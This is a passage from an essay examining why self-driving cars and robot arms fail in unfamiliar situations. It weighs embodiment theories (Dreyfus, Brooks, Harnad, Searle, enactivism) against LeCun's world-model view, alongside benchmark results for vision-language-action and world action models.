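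The models could beat chance because the questions contained hints. A question might name the camera and the object's position in the image, and a car near the middle of the front camera's view is probably going straight ahead. The grading of open answers was also lenient. Another language model graded them, and general advice such as keeping a safe distance sounds reasonable whatever is on the road.

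The results differ a good deal between models. On the same multiple-choice questions, the largest model in the Qwen2-VL family fell from 60.0% to 23.5% without images, and Phi-3 fell from 54.5% to 17.5%, so those two were using the images. On questions about the car's own next move, most models scored close to chance even with clear images, so their scores couldn't fall much further. Xie and colleagues conclude that unbalanced data and weak scoring hide the problem, so DriveBench is partly a criticism of driving tests. It covers models from 2024 and earlier, and today's are far stronger.

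In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's reasoning affects its driving. They trained vision-language models on about 50,000 scenes to write out their reasoning and then plan a path. Leaving out the reasoning barely changed the quality of the plans, while leaving out the car's own motion, its recent positions and its navigation goal made them much worse. A version trained with no images and no reasoning planned at least as well as the full one. The training method may explain part of this. GPT-4.1 wrote the example reasoning after being shown the path the human driver went on to take, so the models learned from explanations fitted to a known answer. A further round of reinforcement learning, on 1,000 examples, did not make the plans depend on the reasoning.

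Oh and Lee (2026), in *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason*, tested whether models' decisions depend on the cause of an accident. They trained five small open models on accident videos, with and without a step in which the model considers what would have happened if the cause had been absent. Then they hid parts of the video before the collision. People mostly changed their decision when the object that caused the accident was hidden. One typical model, trained with the extra step, changed its decision in 52% of cases when the cause was hidden, 55% when an irrelevant object was, and 52% when a patch of background was. The extra step also made the models more cautious. In ordinary videos without an accident, versions of this model trained with the step chose to stop or slow down 61 to 69% of the time, compared with 12 to 25% for versions trained without it.

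A model that changes its output half the time when a patch of background is masked may be reacting to the mask itself, which is unlike anything in its training data. It would still be failing to pick out what matters, but in a less interesting way. Oh and Lee also warn that their results may not apply to closed commercial models or to models built specifically for driving.

### What should happen if the view is right

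The experiments show that networks often drive, or talk about driving, without using the features of a scene that a person would give as reasons. They are weaker evidence that networks have to work this way, because changing the data, the test or the design often changes the result. Mitchell, Marcus and Cummings need this stronger claim, and the best evidence for it would come from how cars fail on the road over time. If each repair gives a car one more pattern but no general understanding, cars should keep failing in new kinds of situations, however many old failures engineers fix.

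The strength of this prediction depends on the shape of the long tail. In the earlier example, there are 10,000 kinds of odd situation, each occurring once in 100 million miles. If a fleet fails the first time it meets each kind and engineers then permanently fix that failure, a new failure comes every 10,000 miles at first, about every 27,000 miles after 100 million miles, and only about every 1.5 million miles after 500 million. Fixing failures one by one would then work, without anyone having to build in common sense.

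If there are also 100,000 kinds of odd event that each occur once in a billion miles, these are rarer than the first group but ten times as numerous, so together they also produce an odd event every 10,000 miles. After 500 million miles, nearly all the kinds in the first group have been met and fixed, but the second group still produces a new failure about every 16,000 miles. If there are third and fourth groups that are rarer still, repairs never catch up. Marcus's "always something new" has to mean a series of groups like this. A person can cope with so many rare events because knowing what a sofa is, or why police would drive slowly side by side, prepares them for thousands of kinds at once.

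Waymo's repeated trouble with school buses, floods, closed lanes and hand signals is what these critics would expect. But any driver, human or not, sometimes fails in unfamiliar situations, and almost any failure can be called a new kind after the fact. A fairer test would define the kinds in advance. Engineers could repair a car's handling of lanes closed with cones, then test it on a lane closed by a parked truck and a worker waving a flag. If the critics are right, the car should do well with the cones and badly with the truck. They would have trouble explaining a car that repeatedly handled such cases correctly on the first try, when the new scenes had only their meaning in common with the old ones.

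## The view that understanding needs a body, and what kind of body

Mitchell's suggestion that machines would have to learn actively in the world, as children do, belongs to an older view that intelligence depends on having a body. Philosophers first used this idea against programs that played chess or answered questions about stories, which had no contact with the things their symbols stood for. But a Waymo taxi has cameras, radar, lidar and wheels, and drives on real streets, and robot arms have joints and grippers. If having a body like these were enough for understanding, the machines would already understand, so the lack of a body can't explain why they fail.

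Sensors and motors give a machine a body only in a minimal sense. People who think understanding needs a body usually mean something more, though they disagree about what. Some think the machines lack practised skill and the rich feedback, especially touch, that people use to acquire it. If so, machines should do worst at tasks that depend on feel, and better sensors and practice should help. Others think the machines' words and labels are not properly connected to things. If so, machines should make mistakes when they have to match a name to an object, and improve when training strengthens that connection. Still others think a machine needs a life of its own to protect. If so, more data and sensors should do little to help it judge what matters when circumstances change.

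### Skill without rules

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who criticized AI research for decades, describes how an adult learns to drive in *Intelligence without representation* (2002). A beginner follows rules, such as shifting to second gear when the speedometer needle points to ten miles an hour. With experience, the driver also uses the sound of the engine, which is hard to describe in words. A competent driver on a curved off-ramp works out whether he is going too fast and then chooses between braking and easing off the gas. An expert just slows down, usually without being aware of it. Dreyfus thinks the expert no longer uses rules and has learned to tell apart a huge number of situations, each with its own response. He suggests the number may be close to the roughly 50,000 types of position that a chess master can distinguish.

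Dreyfus took much of this from the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, who held that skilled people don't need to picture their goal. They sense that something is slightly off and move to correct it, as visitors to a gallery step back from a large painting until they can see it properly. Merleau-Ponty's term for this tendency is usually translated as getting a "maximal grip".

A learned driving policy resembles Dreyfus's expert, since it pairs situations with responses and follows no written rules. Dreyfus thought neural networks were a good model of how experience can shape behavior without stored memories. But he worried about how they generalize, because any two situations are alike in countless ways and a network may group them differently from a person. When a network does something unexpected, Dreyfus notes, we could say that it failed to generalize, or that it had been using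 a different definition of the type of situation all along. Examples include the policy that stopped for brake lights instead of red lights, and an arm that treats a table with familiar groceries on it as the salad dressing task, whether or not the dressing is there.

According to Dreyfus, people mostly group things in the same way because their brains have the same built-in structure and their bodies are similar. Their bodies affect what they encounter and how often, so a child notices things within reach early. People also find similar results satisfying. A network with no front or back, no direction in which it moves more easily, and no emotional response to failure is very unlikely to group things as people do.

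A car has a front and a back, and it moves forward more easily than backward. But its policy learned largely from recordings that engineers selected, and engineers also defined success. Dreyfus could therefore say that the car's body had little influence on what the policy learned. This could reasonably explain the arm's mistakes too, but the training data offer a simpler explanation. Most scenes came with a single instruction, so the arm's policy could succeed in training without locating the bottle. When Fei and colleagues trained a model on more varied camera views, it performed much better when the camera was moved, although its body was the same.

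### The world as its own model

Rodney Brooks, the roboticist whose company made the Roomba vacuum cleaner, built robots based on related ideas. In a 1991 paper also called "Intelligence without representation", he argued for robots that keep checking their sensors instead of planning from a stored description of the room, because the description goes out of date as soon as somebody moves a chair. In *Why Heideggerian AI Failed* (2007), Dreyfus calls this an important advance but compares the robots to ants, because they responded only to fixed features of their surroundings and did not learn. Brooks later worked with Dennett and others on a humanoid robot called Cog. Dreyfus writes that the project achieved none of its goals, though Dennett told him that progress had only been slower than expected.

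Brooks's approach of using the world as its own model works only while the sensors can detect the part of the world that matters, so it suits the missing bottle better than the Cruise crash. A robot that kept checking where the bottle was would not reach for the place it used to be. But the Cruise car needed to allow for a woman whom its software was no longer tracking, and its sensors could detect little of her.

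Brooks also thought that perception and movement were the necessary basis for higher intelligence. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec had observed that it is comparatively easy to get computers to play checkers like an adult and very hard to give them a one-year-old's ability to see and move around. He attributed this to evolution, which has been refining perception and movement in animals for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is so recent that people are still bad at it.

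Moravec's observation is about what is hard to build and doesn't establish that understanding needs a body. If anything, it counts against Brooks, because it describes machines that reason quite well but can't get around a room. *Intelligence without Robots*, a reply to Brooks, argues that robots are neither necessary nor sufficient as a basis for AI research, since programs can deal with other real environments, such as operating systems and databases. Brooks now acknowledges that language models succeeded without the experience of the world that researchers had expected them to need. In 2026, general-purpose reasoning models with no robot training began to operate robots.

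### Touch and the missing bottle

In a more recent essay, *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), Brooks criticizes companies such as Figure and Tesla for trying to teach humanoid robots to use their hands by training them on videos of people at work. The companies hope that large amounts of data will work for dexterity as they did for speech, images and text. Brooks replies that engineers already knew how to put those three kinds of signal into a form that preserved what mattered. Speech software, for example, typically cuts sound into pieces about 25 milliseconds long and splits each into frequency bands. These methods grew out of work on telephone networks, where engineers had to find out which parts of a voice a listener needs.

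Nobody has an equivalent for touch. A human hand has about 17,000 receptors that respond to light pressure, about 1,000 of them at the tip of each finger, and video doesn't record what they sense. Brooks describes two films from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match out of a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, after an anesthetic has numbed her fingertips, she repeatedly fails to pick up a match, fumbles with the one she finally gets, and takes about four times as long.

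The films show how much touch contributes, but she did light the match. She could still feel forces in the rest of her hand and had years of practice, so a robot that learned from video alone would be worse off. Brooks also has a commercial interest, since his company sells wheeled warehouse robots and has had to answer investors who prefer humanoids. Still, his argument leads to the fairly specific prediction that robots trained this way should remain poor at tasks that depend on pressure and slip, like buttoning a shirt, even if they fold towels well. An operator demonstrating towel folding can see whether the grip is good, and an error of a centimeter or more doesn't matter.

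Reaching for a bottle is more like the towel task than the match task. The arm that grasped at nothing went wrong before it could have touched anything, and its cameras showed that the bottle was missing. Touch could have helped only after the gripper closed. Even then, it would have added little for models such as π0, which receive the gripper's position and can therefore detect a missed bottle when the fingers shut completely. A policy can use this information only if it has learned what to do after a failed grasp, and clean demonstrations rarely include one.

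In *Coping with Intentionality*, the philosopher Rouse describes a person who reaches for a light switch that isn't there. The person fumbles for a moment and can't go on without adjusting. Most people would then look for the switch or feel along the wall. A more sensitive gripper would detect a miss sooner, but the added sensitivity would not make the arm start searching.

The Cruise crash is a better example of why touch matters. The car could detect contact crudely, since it stopped when a wheel slipped, but its software classified the slip as a vehicle fault. A driver who felt a wheel go over something would probably have stopped much earlier, because she would have connected the bump with the pedestrian who had just disappeared in front of her.

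### Words connected to things

If you had to learn Chinese using only a dictionary written in Chinese, each entry would lead to more characters you couldn't read. Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, uses this example to ask how a computer's symbols could mean something to the computer itself, instead of only to the people who use it.

Harnad, a cognitive scientist, thinks that adding a camera doesn't solve the problem, because the hard part is picking out the right things in what the camera shows. He proposes that a system learn which features reliably distinguish horses from anything it might confuse with them, probably with a neural network, and attach the name "horse" to those features. It could learn "stripes" the same way. If someone then told it that a zebra is a horse with stripes, it could recognize a zebra the first time it saw one. The new word would get its meaning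 from words already connected to what the system senses.

Uber's car had part of this, because its perception software connected the label "bicycle" to sensor readings, although unreliably. But its designers had decided what followed from the label, such as where a bicycle would go. Harnad describes names that can only sort things into categories as "an inert taxonomy". He would also require a system to combine names into descriptions and to respond to descriptions from others.

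Robot arms fit his theory more closely. The words "salad dressing" should pick out the bottle wherever it stands, but with several of the models that Zhang and colleagues tested, the arm mostly went to where the named object had stood in training. In π0.5 the name also had some connection with the object, though usually a weaker one than with the place. This supports Harnad's point that a camera and an arm don't guarantee the right connection. The obvious remedy, which wouldn't require a different body, is training in which objects often change places, so that the name predicts the object and not the location.

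Harnad also expected ungrounded systems to make absurd mistakes. His example is a program that describes a scene correctly but doesn't "know" that a telephone still exists after somebody hangs up and leaves the room. The Cruise software made a similar mistake about the woman under the car, even though it had labeled her correctly before the crash. Connecting a label to a person in view evidently doesn't provide the knowledge that she is still there when she is out of view.

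### Searle inside the robot

John Searle, a philosopher at Berkeley, argued that no computer, even one with a robot body, could understand anything merely by running a program. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), he imagines himself locked in a room with an English rulebook for matching Chinese symbols to other Chinese symbols. People outside pass in questions, and he follows the rules to produce answers as good as a native speaker's, without understanding a word of Chinese. A computer running the same program has nothing more than he has, so in his view it doesn't understand Chinese either.

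One common answer, which Searle calls the robot reply, is to put the computer inside a robot with a camera, arms and legs. The robot could then see a hamburger and pick it up, as well as produce the word for it. Searle points out that anyone who gives this reply concedes that understanding takes more than manipulating symbols. He then imagines himself inside the robot in place of the computer. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he sends out move the legs, but he doesn't know this. He is still only following the rules, and he thinks the robot understands no more than he does.

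Harnad's proposal avoids part of this answer. In Searle's version, the camera's output reaches him as symbols, while in Harnad's, the parts that pick out horses are not symbolic and work on something closer to the image itself. Moravec objects to the argument more generally. In *Letter from Hans Moravec*, he estimates that a person working by hand would need perhaps 50,000 years to produce one second of intelligent conversation. He thinks the understanding would be in the changing pattern of symbols on billions of sheets of notes, so we shouldn't expect to find it in the person's head.

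Whichever side is right, Searle's argument can't explain why a car drives into a flood. It is about whether a machine grasps meaning, and it applies equally to a car that never makes a mistake. Searle agrees that people could not help attributing a mind to a robot that behaved just like a person, at least until they learned that a program controlled it.

### Something to lose

Enactivism is a family of views on which thinking grows out of an organism's activity in its surroundings. *Living systems* notes that philosophers apply the label to many positions. It reserves the label for the views of those, including Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Ezequiel Di Paolo, for whom the way living things produce and maintain themselves is central. Sugar matters to a bacterium, for example, because the bacterium will die without food, and sugar would matter to it even if nobody had ever called sugar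 valuable.

Di Paolo (2010), in *Robotics Inspired in the Organism*, calls this kind of activity "sense-making" and regards it as the hallmark of cognition. He argues that it requires autonomy, which he defines as "operational closure", meaning roughly that a system's processes depend on and sustain one another. Tom Froese and Tom Ziemke applied similar ideas to AI in 2009. They argued that continuous sensing and moving let a robot keep up with a changing world but don't enable it to determine for itself which changes are relevant.

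Dreyfus ended up close to this view. He said that people in a classroom ignore the chalk dust in the corners but notice the windows when it gets too warm. What they notice depends on their needs and past experience. He concluded that a machine would need a model of a body very much like ours, with our desires, pleasures and pains, before it could learn to act intelligently in our world. He thought there was no chance that anyone would build such a model.

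Kingson Man and the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio are more hopeful. In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), they propose robots that regulate their own internal condition, as a body regulates its temperature. These robots would have self-preservation as a goal and some equivalent of feelings. Man and Damasio expect this to make them work better across a range of environments.

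*Need is All You Need* (Man, Damasio and Neven, 2022) tested a small part of the idea on a network that recognizes handwritten digits. Digits from 0 to 4 could lower the network's learning rate, which determines how much it changes after each example, and digits from 5 to 9 could raise it. At regular intervals, the network classified a digit and then simulated its performance on recent images with and without the digit's effect. It accepted the effect only if its accuracy would improve. A wrong classification could therefore lead the network to make a bad decision about its own ability to learn.

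The researchers then repeatedly swapped the labels of two randomly chosen digits, so that a zero might now count as a nine. Without any swaps, an ordinary network with a fixed learning rate did slightly better than the vulnerable one. With a swap every 100 images, the ordinary network's performance fell almost to chance, while the vulnerable one kept improving.

This is weak evidence that vulnerability helps. A network that can raise its learning rate has an advantage when labels keep changing, whether or not digits can harm it. The researchers compared it with networks whose rates were fixed or changed randomly, but not with one that chose its rate by the same simulation without depending on the digits. They also acknowledge that they used only two simple image sets, digits and clothing, and did not compare their method with standard ones that adjust learning automatically.

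It's also unclear whether the network has anything at stake in the enactivists' sense. Di Paolo had earlier simulated robots that moved toward light and could recover after their visual field was inverted, because their connections changed when the network's activity left a certain range. Man and colleagues object that designers had simply labeled some values "homeostatic" and that the robots' own operation was never at risk. This objection may also apply to Man and colleagues' own network, since its designers decided that a 3 would slow its learning and a 7 would speed it up.

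### Stakes and floodwater

A person in the flooded Waymo car in San Antonio would have been risking their life. That is a strong reason to stop, but only for someone who realizes that a couple of feet of moving water can carry a car away. People still risk their lives by driving into floods because they misjudge the depth.

If Waymo's software underestimated the depth of the water, a stake in its own survival would not have corrected the estimate, but it might have helped if the software gave too much weight to the danger of being hit from behind. Waymo's engineers could get the same result by increasing the penalty for entering water. An enactivist would say, perhaps rightly, that the penalty expresses the engineers' concern and not the car's, but the car would stop in either case.

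Having something at stake also does little to help a system learn when its first mistake is fatal. The digit network could make many errors because each one changed its learning rate only a little, whereas a car may be destroyed in its first deep flood. Animals avoid some such dangers through inherited fears. Waymo could instead restrict thousands of cars after the flood had swept one away.

The freeway incidents fit the enactivist view somewhat better. Waymo said one cause was that the cars put too much weight on avoiding other hazards, which is a misjudgment of what matters. The cars also kept entering closed lanes after the company gave construction zones a higher priority. An enactivist could take this as evidence that adjusting priorities from outside doesn't work well. But the cars may have entered the later closures because they failed to recognize them, and Waymo has not published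 enough to tell.

### People who operate other bodies

People can work through bodies quite unlike their own. To record demonstrations, operators often control a robot arm remotely by moving a matching arm or a pair of hand controllers. Brooks notes that they get very little touch feedback and can't do much more with the robot's fingers than open and close them. They can still fold towels. Operators also have little at stake physically, since they feel no pain when the gripper is crushed.

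If someone asked such an operator for the missing salad dressing, she would look around the table. She would be using the same arm, gripper and cameras as the policy, so the difference must lie in what controls the arm. This is a serious objection to the idea that a robot needs better hands or a vulnerable body to cope with a missing bottle.

Those who think understanding needs a body can reply that the operator has lived in one all her life, and knows how bottles and towels behave because she has handled thousands of them. This is plausible but hard to test, since every operator has had that experience. Nor does the experience guarantee success. The remote worker who wrongly told a Waymo car that a school bus had no active signals had presumably seen many school buses.

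The reply also changes the claim. The robot no longer needs a rich body, as long as its controller has what people learned through theirs. Text, video and demonstrations may be enough to pass on much of that. Language models have learned far more from text than Brooks and most of his colleagues expected. The recordings leave out touch, though, and a robot that copies a remote operator also copies the clumsiness of working without touch. But people have often written about and filmed bottles that someone has moved and cars stuck in floods, so a machine could learn about both without ever having felt a bottle or feared drowning.

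## The view that the machines lack a model of the world

A driver who has seen floods only on film can still picture the car floating away before driving into the water. Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta, argues that today's machines can't do this because they lack a world model, an internal model that predicts what will happen next, in particular as a result of the machine's own actions. Engineers like this explanation because a world model is something they can build. They can also test the explanation by checking whether cars and robot arms with good world models fail less often when conditions change.

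### Imagining an action before taking it

Feng, Wang and Yang (2025), in *A Survey of World Models for Autonomous Driving*, describe how such a model works. One network compresses the sensor readings into a short list of numbers, the hidden state $z_t$. Another takes this state and a possible action $a_t$ and predicts the next state:

$$\hat{z}_{t+1} = f(z_t, a_t).$$

The machine can feed each prediction back into the model and so rehearse many steps ahead. To plan, it tries several actions in the model, gives each predicted outcome a cost $C$, and carries out the cheapest:

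$$a_t^{*} = \arg\min_{a}\; C\big(f(z_t, a)\big).$$

Suppose a car comes to standing water and can either stop or drive through slowly. Its engineers have set the cost of stopping at 5, for the delay and the small risk of being hit from behind. Driving through shallow water costs 1, and driving into water deep enough to disable the car costs 1,000. The cameras show only the surface, so the world model predicts a probability $p$ that the water is too deep. The average cost of driving through is then

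$$(1-p)\cdot 1 + p \cdot 1000 = 1 + 999p,$$

which is less than 5 only if $p$ is below about 0.4%. If the model predicts 0.1%, driving through seems to cost about 2, and the car goes in. If the true probability is 10%, the real average cost is about 101. The planner compared the two actions correctly, but the prediction of depth was wrong.

A model could easily learn that wrong prediction from ordinary driving. Imagine recordings of 1,000 flooded stretches that look alike on camera, 100 of them too deep. Drivers stop at 99 of the deep ones, because they know the road or saw somebody else turn back, and drive into the other 901 stretches. One of those 901 cars gets into trouble, or 0.11%. The recordings show what happens after people decide to drive in, but the planner needs a prediction of what would happen if the car drove in regardless. De Haan and colleagues' dashboard light raised the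 same problem. Feng and colleagues include the machine's action in their general definition of a world model, but their formula for driving leaves it out and predicts the next scene from past camera and lidar readings alone.

Better predictions wouldn't help if the penalties were wrong. If the engineers had set the penalty for stopping at 200, the car would drive into the floodwater even with a correct estimate of 10%. A world model would therefore fix only some of the possible causes of the flood accident in San Antonio.

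Self-driving cars also make some predictions. Uber's software predicted paths, but it kept discarding the tracking history it based them on. Cruise's software predicted the paths of both the pedestrian and the Nissan but did not check whether the two would collide. These cars had very narrow models of the world, which covered only what their designers had thought of.

### LeCun and the teenage driver

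In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), LeCun argues that a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours of practice because they already know how the world works. A learner who has never skidded knows that taking a bend too fast is dangerous, while a system that learns by trial and error may have to run off the road thousands of times in simulation to learn this. LeCun describes common sense as a collection of world models that tell us what is likely, plausible or impossible. Unlike Mitchell, who thinks machines may need innate knowledge and active learning, he expects them to learn most of this by watching video.

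The 20 hours measure how fast people learn, not how well they drive. New teenage drivers crash much more often than experienced ones, and Waymo's cars have a better safety record than human drivers in general. The comparison is most useful for explaining why people need so few examples of rare events.

LeCun also proposes that a machine should predict an abstract representation of the next scene rather than every pixel. A video of a street with trees can continue in countless ways because every leaf moves, and a model that has to generate each pixel uses much of its capacity on leaves. LeCun's joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) can leave out the leaves and keep a passing truck. The network could learn to represent every scene identically, which would make its predictions perfectly accurate but useless, so designers have to add safeguards against this.

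A second danger, which is harder to remove, is that such a model may miss something important because it is hard to predict. For example, the ripples that reveal a strong current look a lot like the detail the model learns to ignore.

### V-JEPA 2

LeCun's group tested the idea on robots in *V-JEPA 2* (2025). They first trained a network on more than a million hours of internet video to predict the representation of hidden parts of each video. *World Models* (2026), a survey, describes this as learning which aspects of the future are predictable and relevant. They then trained a second network on less than 62 hours of robot video to predict how the representation changes when the robot's arm moves.

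To give the arm a task, the researchers showed it a photograph of the desired result. The planner sampled many movements, predicted the representation each would lead to, and picked the movement whose predicted representation was closest to that of the photograph. The arm made the first part of that movement, and then the planner repeated the process. In two laboratories that had contributed no training data, the arm picked up and placed cups in 80% of trials and boxes in 65%.

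This resembles LeCun's account of the teenager, who watches a lot and then practices a little. But a million hours is 114 years, and a 16-year-old has been awake for less than a tenth of that. The planner also took about 16 seconds to choose each movement. For picking and placing, people had to supply photographs of intermediate steps, such as the gripper holding the cup, so they did part of the planning. The experiment shows that a machine can use a learned world model to act in a new room, though only on short and simple tasks.

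Meta released a successor, V-JEPA 2.1, in 2026. Two groups used its representations in policies that also predict the future. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for World Modeling in Vision-Language-Action Models?*, found that V-JEPA 2.1 gave the largest gain on LIBERO-Plus in one design but made another perform worse than it did without a world model. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters in Designing World Action Models*, found that representations combining several video frames, including V-JEPA's, helped on familiar tasks but did worse than single-frame ones on LIBERO-Plus. They suggest that these representations contain fixed patterns of motion that become unreliable when conditions change.

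### Other things called world models

Researchers use the term "world model" for several different kinds of system. Zeng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Research on World Models Is Not Merely Injecting World Knowledge into Specific Tasks*, trace the term to a 2018 paper by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber, whose system had separate parts for vision, prediction and action. They complain that researchers now apply the term to almost any model with some knowledge of the world added, including video generators that never act.

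The Waymo World Model, announced in February 2026, is the simulator that generates the company's artificial tornadoes and elephants. Waymo built it on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive scenes, and uses it to train and test its driving software. Engineers can change what the simulated car does, which makes the simulator a world model in the formal sense, but cars on the road don't run it before acting. Waymo's published examples include a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture, and about two months after the announcement one of its cars drove into real floodwater in San Antonio. A simulated flood can train a car to stop only if the water carries the car away at a realistic depth, which is much harder to simulate than floating furniture.

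World action models (WAMs), by contrast, control the robot directly. Developers usually start with a video generator and train it further to output movements along with future images. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do World Action Models Generalize Better than VLAs?*, write the difference from a vision-language-action model (VLA) in terms of the current state $h_t$, the next state $h_{t+1}$ and the action $a_t$. A VLA learns $p(a_t \mid h_t)$. A WAM learns either both together, $p(h_{t+1}, a_t \mid h_t)$, or one after the other:

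$$p(h_{t+1} \mid h_t)\; g(a_t \mid h_t, h_{t+1}).$$

In the second version, the model predicts how the scene will look and then computes which movement would produce that result. NVIDIA, which develops several WAMs, argues that video is the better starting point because a vision-language model only learns to produce text about images and doesn't learn what happens to a mug when a gripper closes on it.

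Neither formula requires the model to compare alternatives. In front of the flood, LeCun's planner would predict the outcomes of both stopping and driving in, while a basic WAM would predict one continuation, probably the one most common in its training data. Some WAMs can do more. Cosmos-Policy, for example, also predicts how good an outcome will be and can use that prediction to plan.

### Scores on changed tasks

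If predicting the future helps a robot understand its surroundings better, WAMs should do better than VLAs when the camera, lighting or layout changes. LIBERO-Plus tests this with altered versions of the LIBERO tasks. *RoboLab* (2026) introduced a harder benchmark of 120 simulated tasks, because existing tests often resemble the training data too closely. The percentage scores below come from Zhang and colleagues, from *ΔWAM* (2026), and from the RoboLab leaderboard as *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports it.

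| Model | Type | LIBERO-Plus | RoboLab |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | VLA | 53.6 | 5.0 |
| π0.5 | VLA | 85.7 | 28.0 |
| GR00T N1.6 | VLA | – | 7.2 |
| GE-Act | WAM | 80.3 | – |
| Cosmos-Policy | WAM | 82.2 | – |
| ΔWAM | WAM | 87.8 | – |
| DreamZero | WAM | – | 25.7 |
| Cosmos3-Nano | WAM | – | 36.8 |
| FLUX 3 Action | WAM | – | 42.9 |

On LIBERO-Plus, the best WAMs and VLAs score almost the same. WAMs have a clearer lead on RoboLab, including on its most complex tasks, where *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026) lists Cosmos3-Nano at 25.3% and π0.5 at 13.5%. But DreamZero, a WAM, scores slightly lower overall than π0.5 despite having about four times as many weights. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026) had reported that DreamZero generalized more than twice as well as leading VLAs to new tasks and environments on real robots. GPT-6 Astra,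 a general-purpose reasoning model, beat all of these policies on RoboLab with 57.1%.

Scores often differ more among VLAs, or among WAMs, than between the two types. When Zhang and colleagues reran π0 with another version of its code, its LIBERO-Plus score rose from 53.6% to 69.4%. *Faster-WAM* (2026) describes a WAM that scores 78.3%, almost 27 points more than an earlier WAM built on the same video generator. A model's ranking also depends on which models it is compared with. *VLA-JEPA* (2026), a VLA with an added world model, came first on five of the seven kinds of change in its own comparison, but only on reworded instructions in Zhang and colleagues' larger one.

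Zhang and colleagues also compared models on two-armed tasks. LingBot-VA, a WAM, succeeded in 74.2% of the changed tasks and π0.5 in 58.6%. LingBot-VA handled poor lighting and clutter very well, but its success rate fell from 92.1% to 28.9% when the camera moved and to 36.2% when the arms started in a different pose. Training on a lot of video evidently doesn't teach a robot how its own arm will look from a new angle.

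The researchers see the main advantage of WAMs in training. Cosmos-Policy got close to π0.5 on LIBERO-Plus without the large collection of robot recordings that π0.5 learned from. The main drawback is that the WAMs took at least 4.8 times as long as π0.5 to produce each batch of movements.

### Which part of the difference matters

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* that comparisons like these combine three separate choices developers make: which network to start from, whether to train it to predict the future, and whether it keeps predicting while the robot works. A difference in scores could come from any of the three.

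Yu and colleagues therefore changed one choice at a time. They replaced image generation with a simpler exercise, in which the network sees the current scene and predicts how another, fixed network would represent a later one. After training, they removed the part that made these predictions, so the finished robot imagines nothing. On a sample of 1,506 LIBERO-Plus tasks, the success rates, in percent, were:

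| Starting network | No future prediction | Generates future images | Predicts a representation of the future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video generator | 45.6 | 55.3 | 64.5 |
| Image generator | 61.4 | 65.3 | 80.0 |
| Vision-language model | 77.0 | – | 81.1 |

Learning to predict the future helped all three networks, but the robots didn't have to generate images. The vision-language model did best, though the networks differ in other ways, so the table can't establish which kind is best to start from. It does suggest that much of the supposed contrast between VLAs and WAMs is a difference in training exercises, which either type can use. It also supports LeCun's preference for abstract prediction.

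Some of the gain may come from something other than predicting the future. When Yu and colleagues had the image-generator version predict a representation of the current scene instead of a later one, it still improved from 61.4% to 69.7%. The video-generator version didn't improve in this test, so its gain seems to have depended on predicting a later scene.

Ma and colleagues tried four ways of adding future prediction to the same VLA. All four raised its LIBERO-Plus score, from 71.8% to between 72.9 and 76.2%. The gain was larger on a real robot, from 45.0% to between 56.3 and 73.8%, and prediction helped most with long tasks and moving objects. That makes sense for moving objects, since the robot has to aim at where they will be. But three of the four made the robot slightly worse when the arm started in a different pose. One of them also lowered the success rate of π0.5, a model that already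 had extensive robot training, by more than five points on another benchmark.

It is less clear whether a robot benefits from predicting the future while it works. *Flex-π* (2026) describes a model that can run with or without future prediction. With prediction switched off, it scored 88.6% on LIBERO-Plus, higher than any model in the table of scores. But in Tang and colleagues' experiments, models whose action part could read the predicted future scored about 15 to 16 points higher on LIBERO-Plus than matched models that couldn't, though slightly lower on familiar tasks.

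Tang and colleagues then altered the scenes that two of these models predicted. Mixing noise into the scenes changed the resulting movements by less than 1% and hardly affected success. Swapping the order of two predicted moments lowered success on LIBERO-Plus by 24 to 32%. The researchers conclude that the models rely mainly on the order of events and tolerate errors in what the scenes contain. But even the strongest noise left half of the original signal, so the models may have recovered most of the content. A better test would replace the predicted scene with a clear but false one, in which the bottle stands somewhere else, and check whether the arm reaches there.

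That test would address a gap noted in a survey of the field, which The Decoder covers in *World action models give robots the ability to simulate consequences*. Researchers have no standard measure of whether a robot's predicted future matches the movement it makes. The survey also warns that a model that confidently predicts a wrong future could start a long chain of actions that is hard to stop.

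### Good directions from an impossible map

A model can predict very well without accurately representing what it is predicting. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained networks on turn-by-turn directions for taxi trips in Manhattan, without giving them a map. Given a starting point and a destination, the networks produced directions in which nearly every turn was legal.

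Vafa and colleagues then checked whether the networks had learned the street plan. If two routes reach the same corner on the way to the same destination, every way of continuing the first should also work for the second, so a network that has learned the map should treat them alike. The network trained on shortest routes passed this check only about a tenth of the time. When the researchers drew the map that its directions implied, it contained streets that don't exist, some running over others at impossible angles.

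The faulty map made little difference until the researchers occasionally forced the network to take a different legal turn, as a closed street would. It then often failed to find a new route. Detours at just 1% of the turns cut its success rate from almost 100% to about two-thirds. A network trained on random wandering learned a much better map and coped well with detours, probably because it had seen many more ways of getting from one corner to another.

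In a follow-up, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a network on the orbits of planets in simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' positions accurately, but when the researchers trained it further to predict the forces on the planets, its predictions did not fit any sensible law of gravity. The formula that best described the predicted forces changed from one set of solar systems to another, although Newton's law applies to all of the systems.

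A self-driving car could have the same weakness, predicting accurately on thousands of ordinary trips with a model that fails when a lane is closed. But the networks in these studies were small and learned from one kind of data, and the wandering network shows that prediction alone can produce a good map when the training is varied enough. The results show that accurate prediction doesn't guarantee a sound model, but not that networks can't learn one.

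### Physics in generated video

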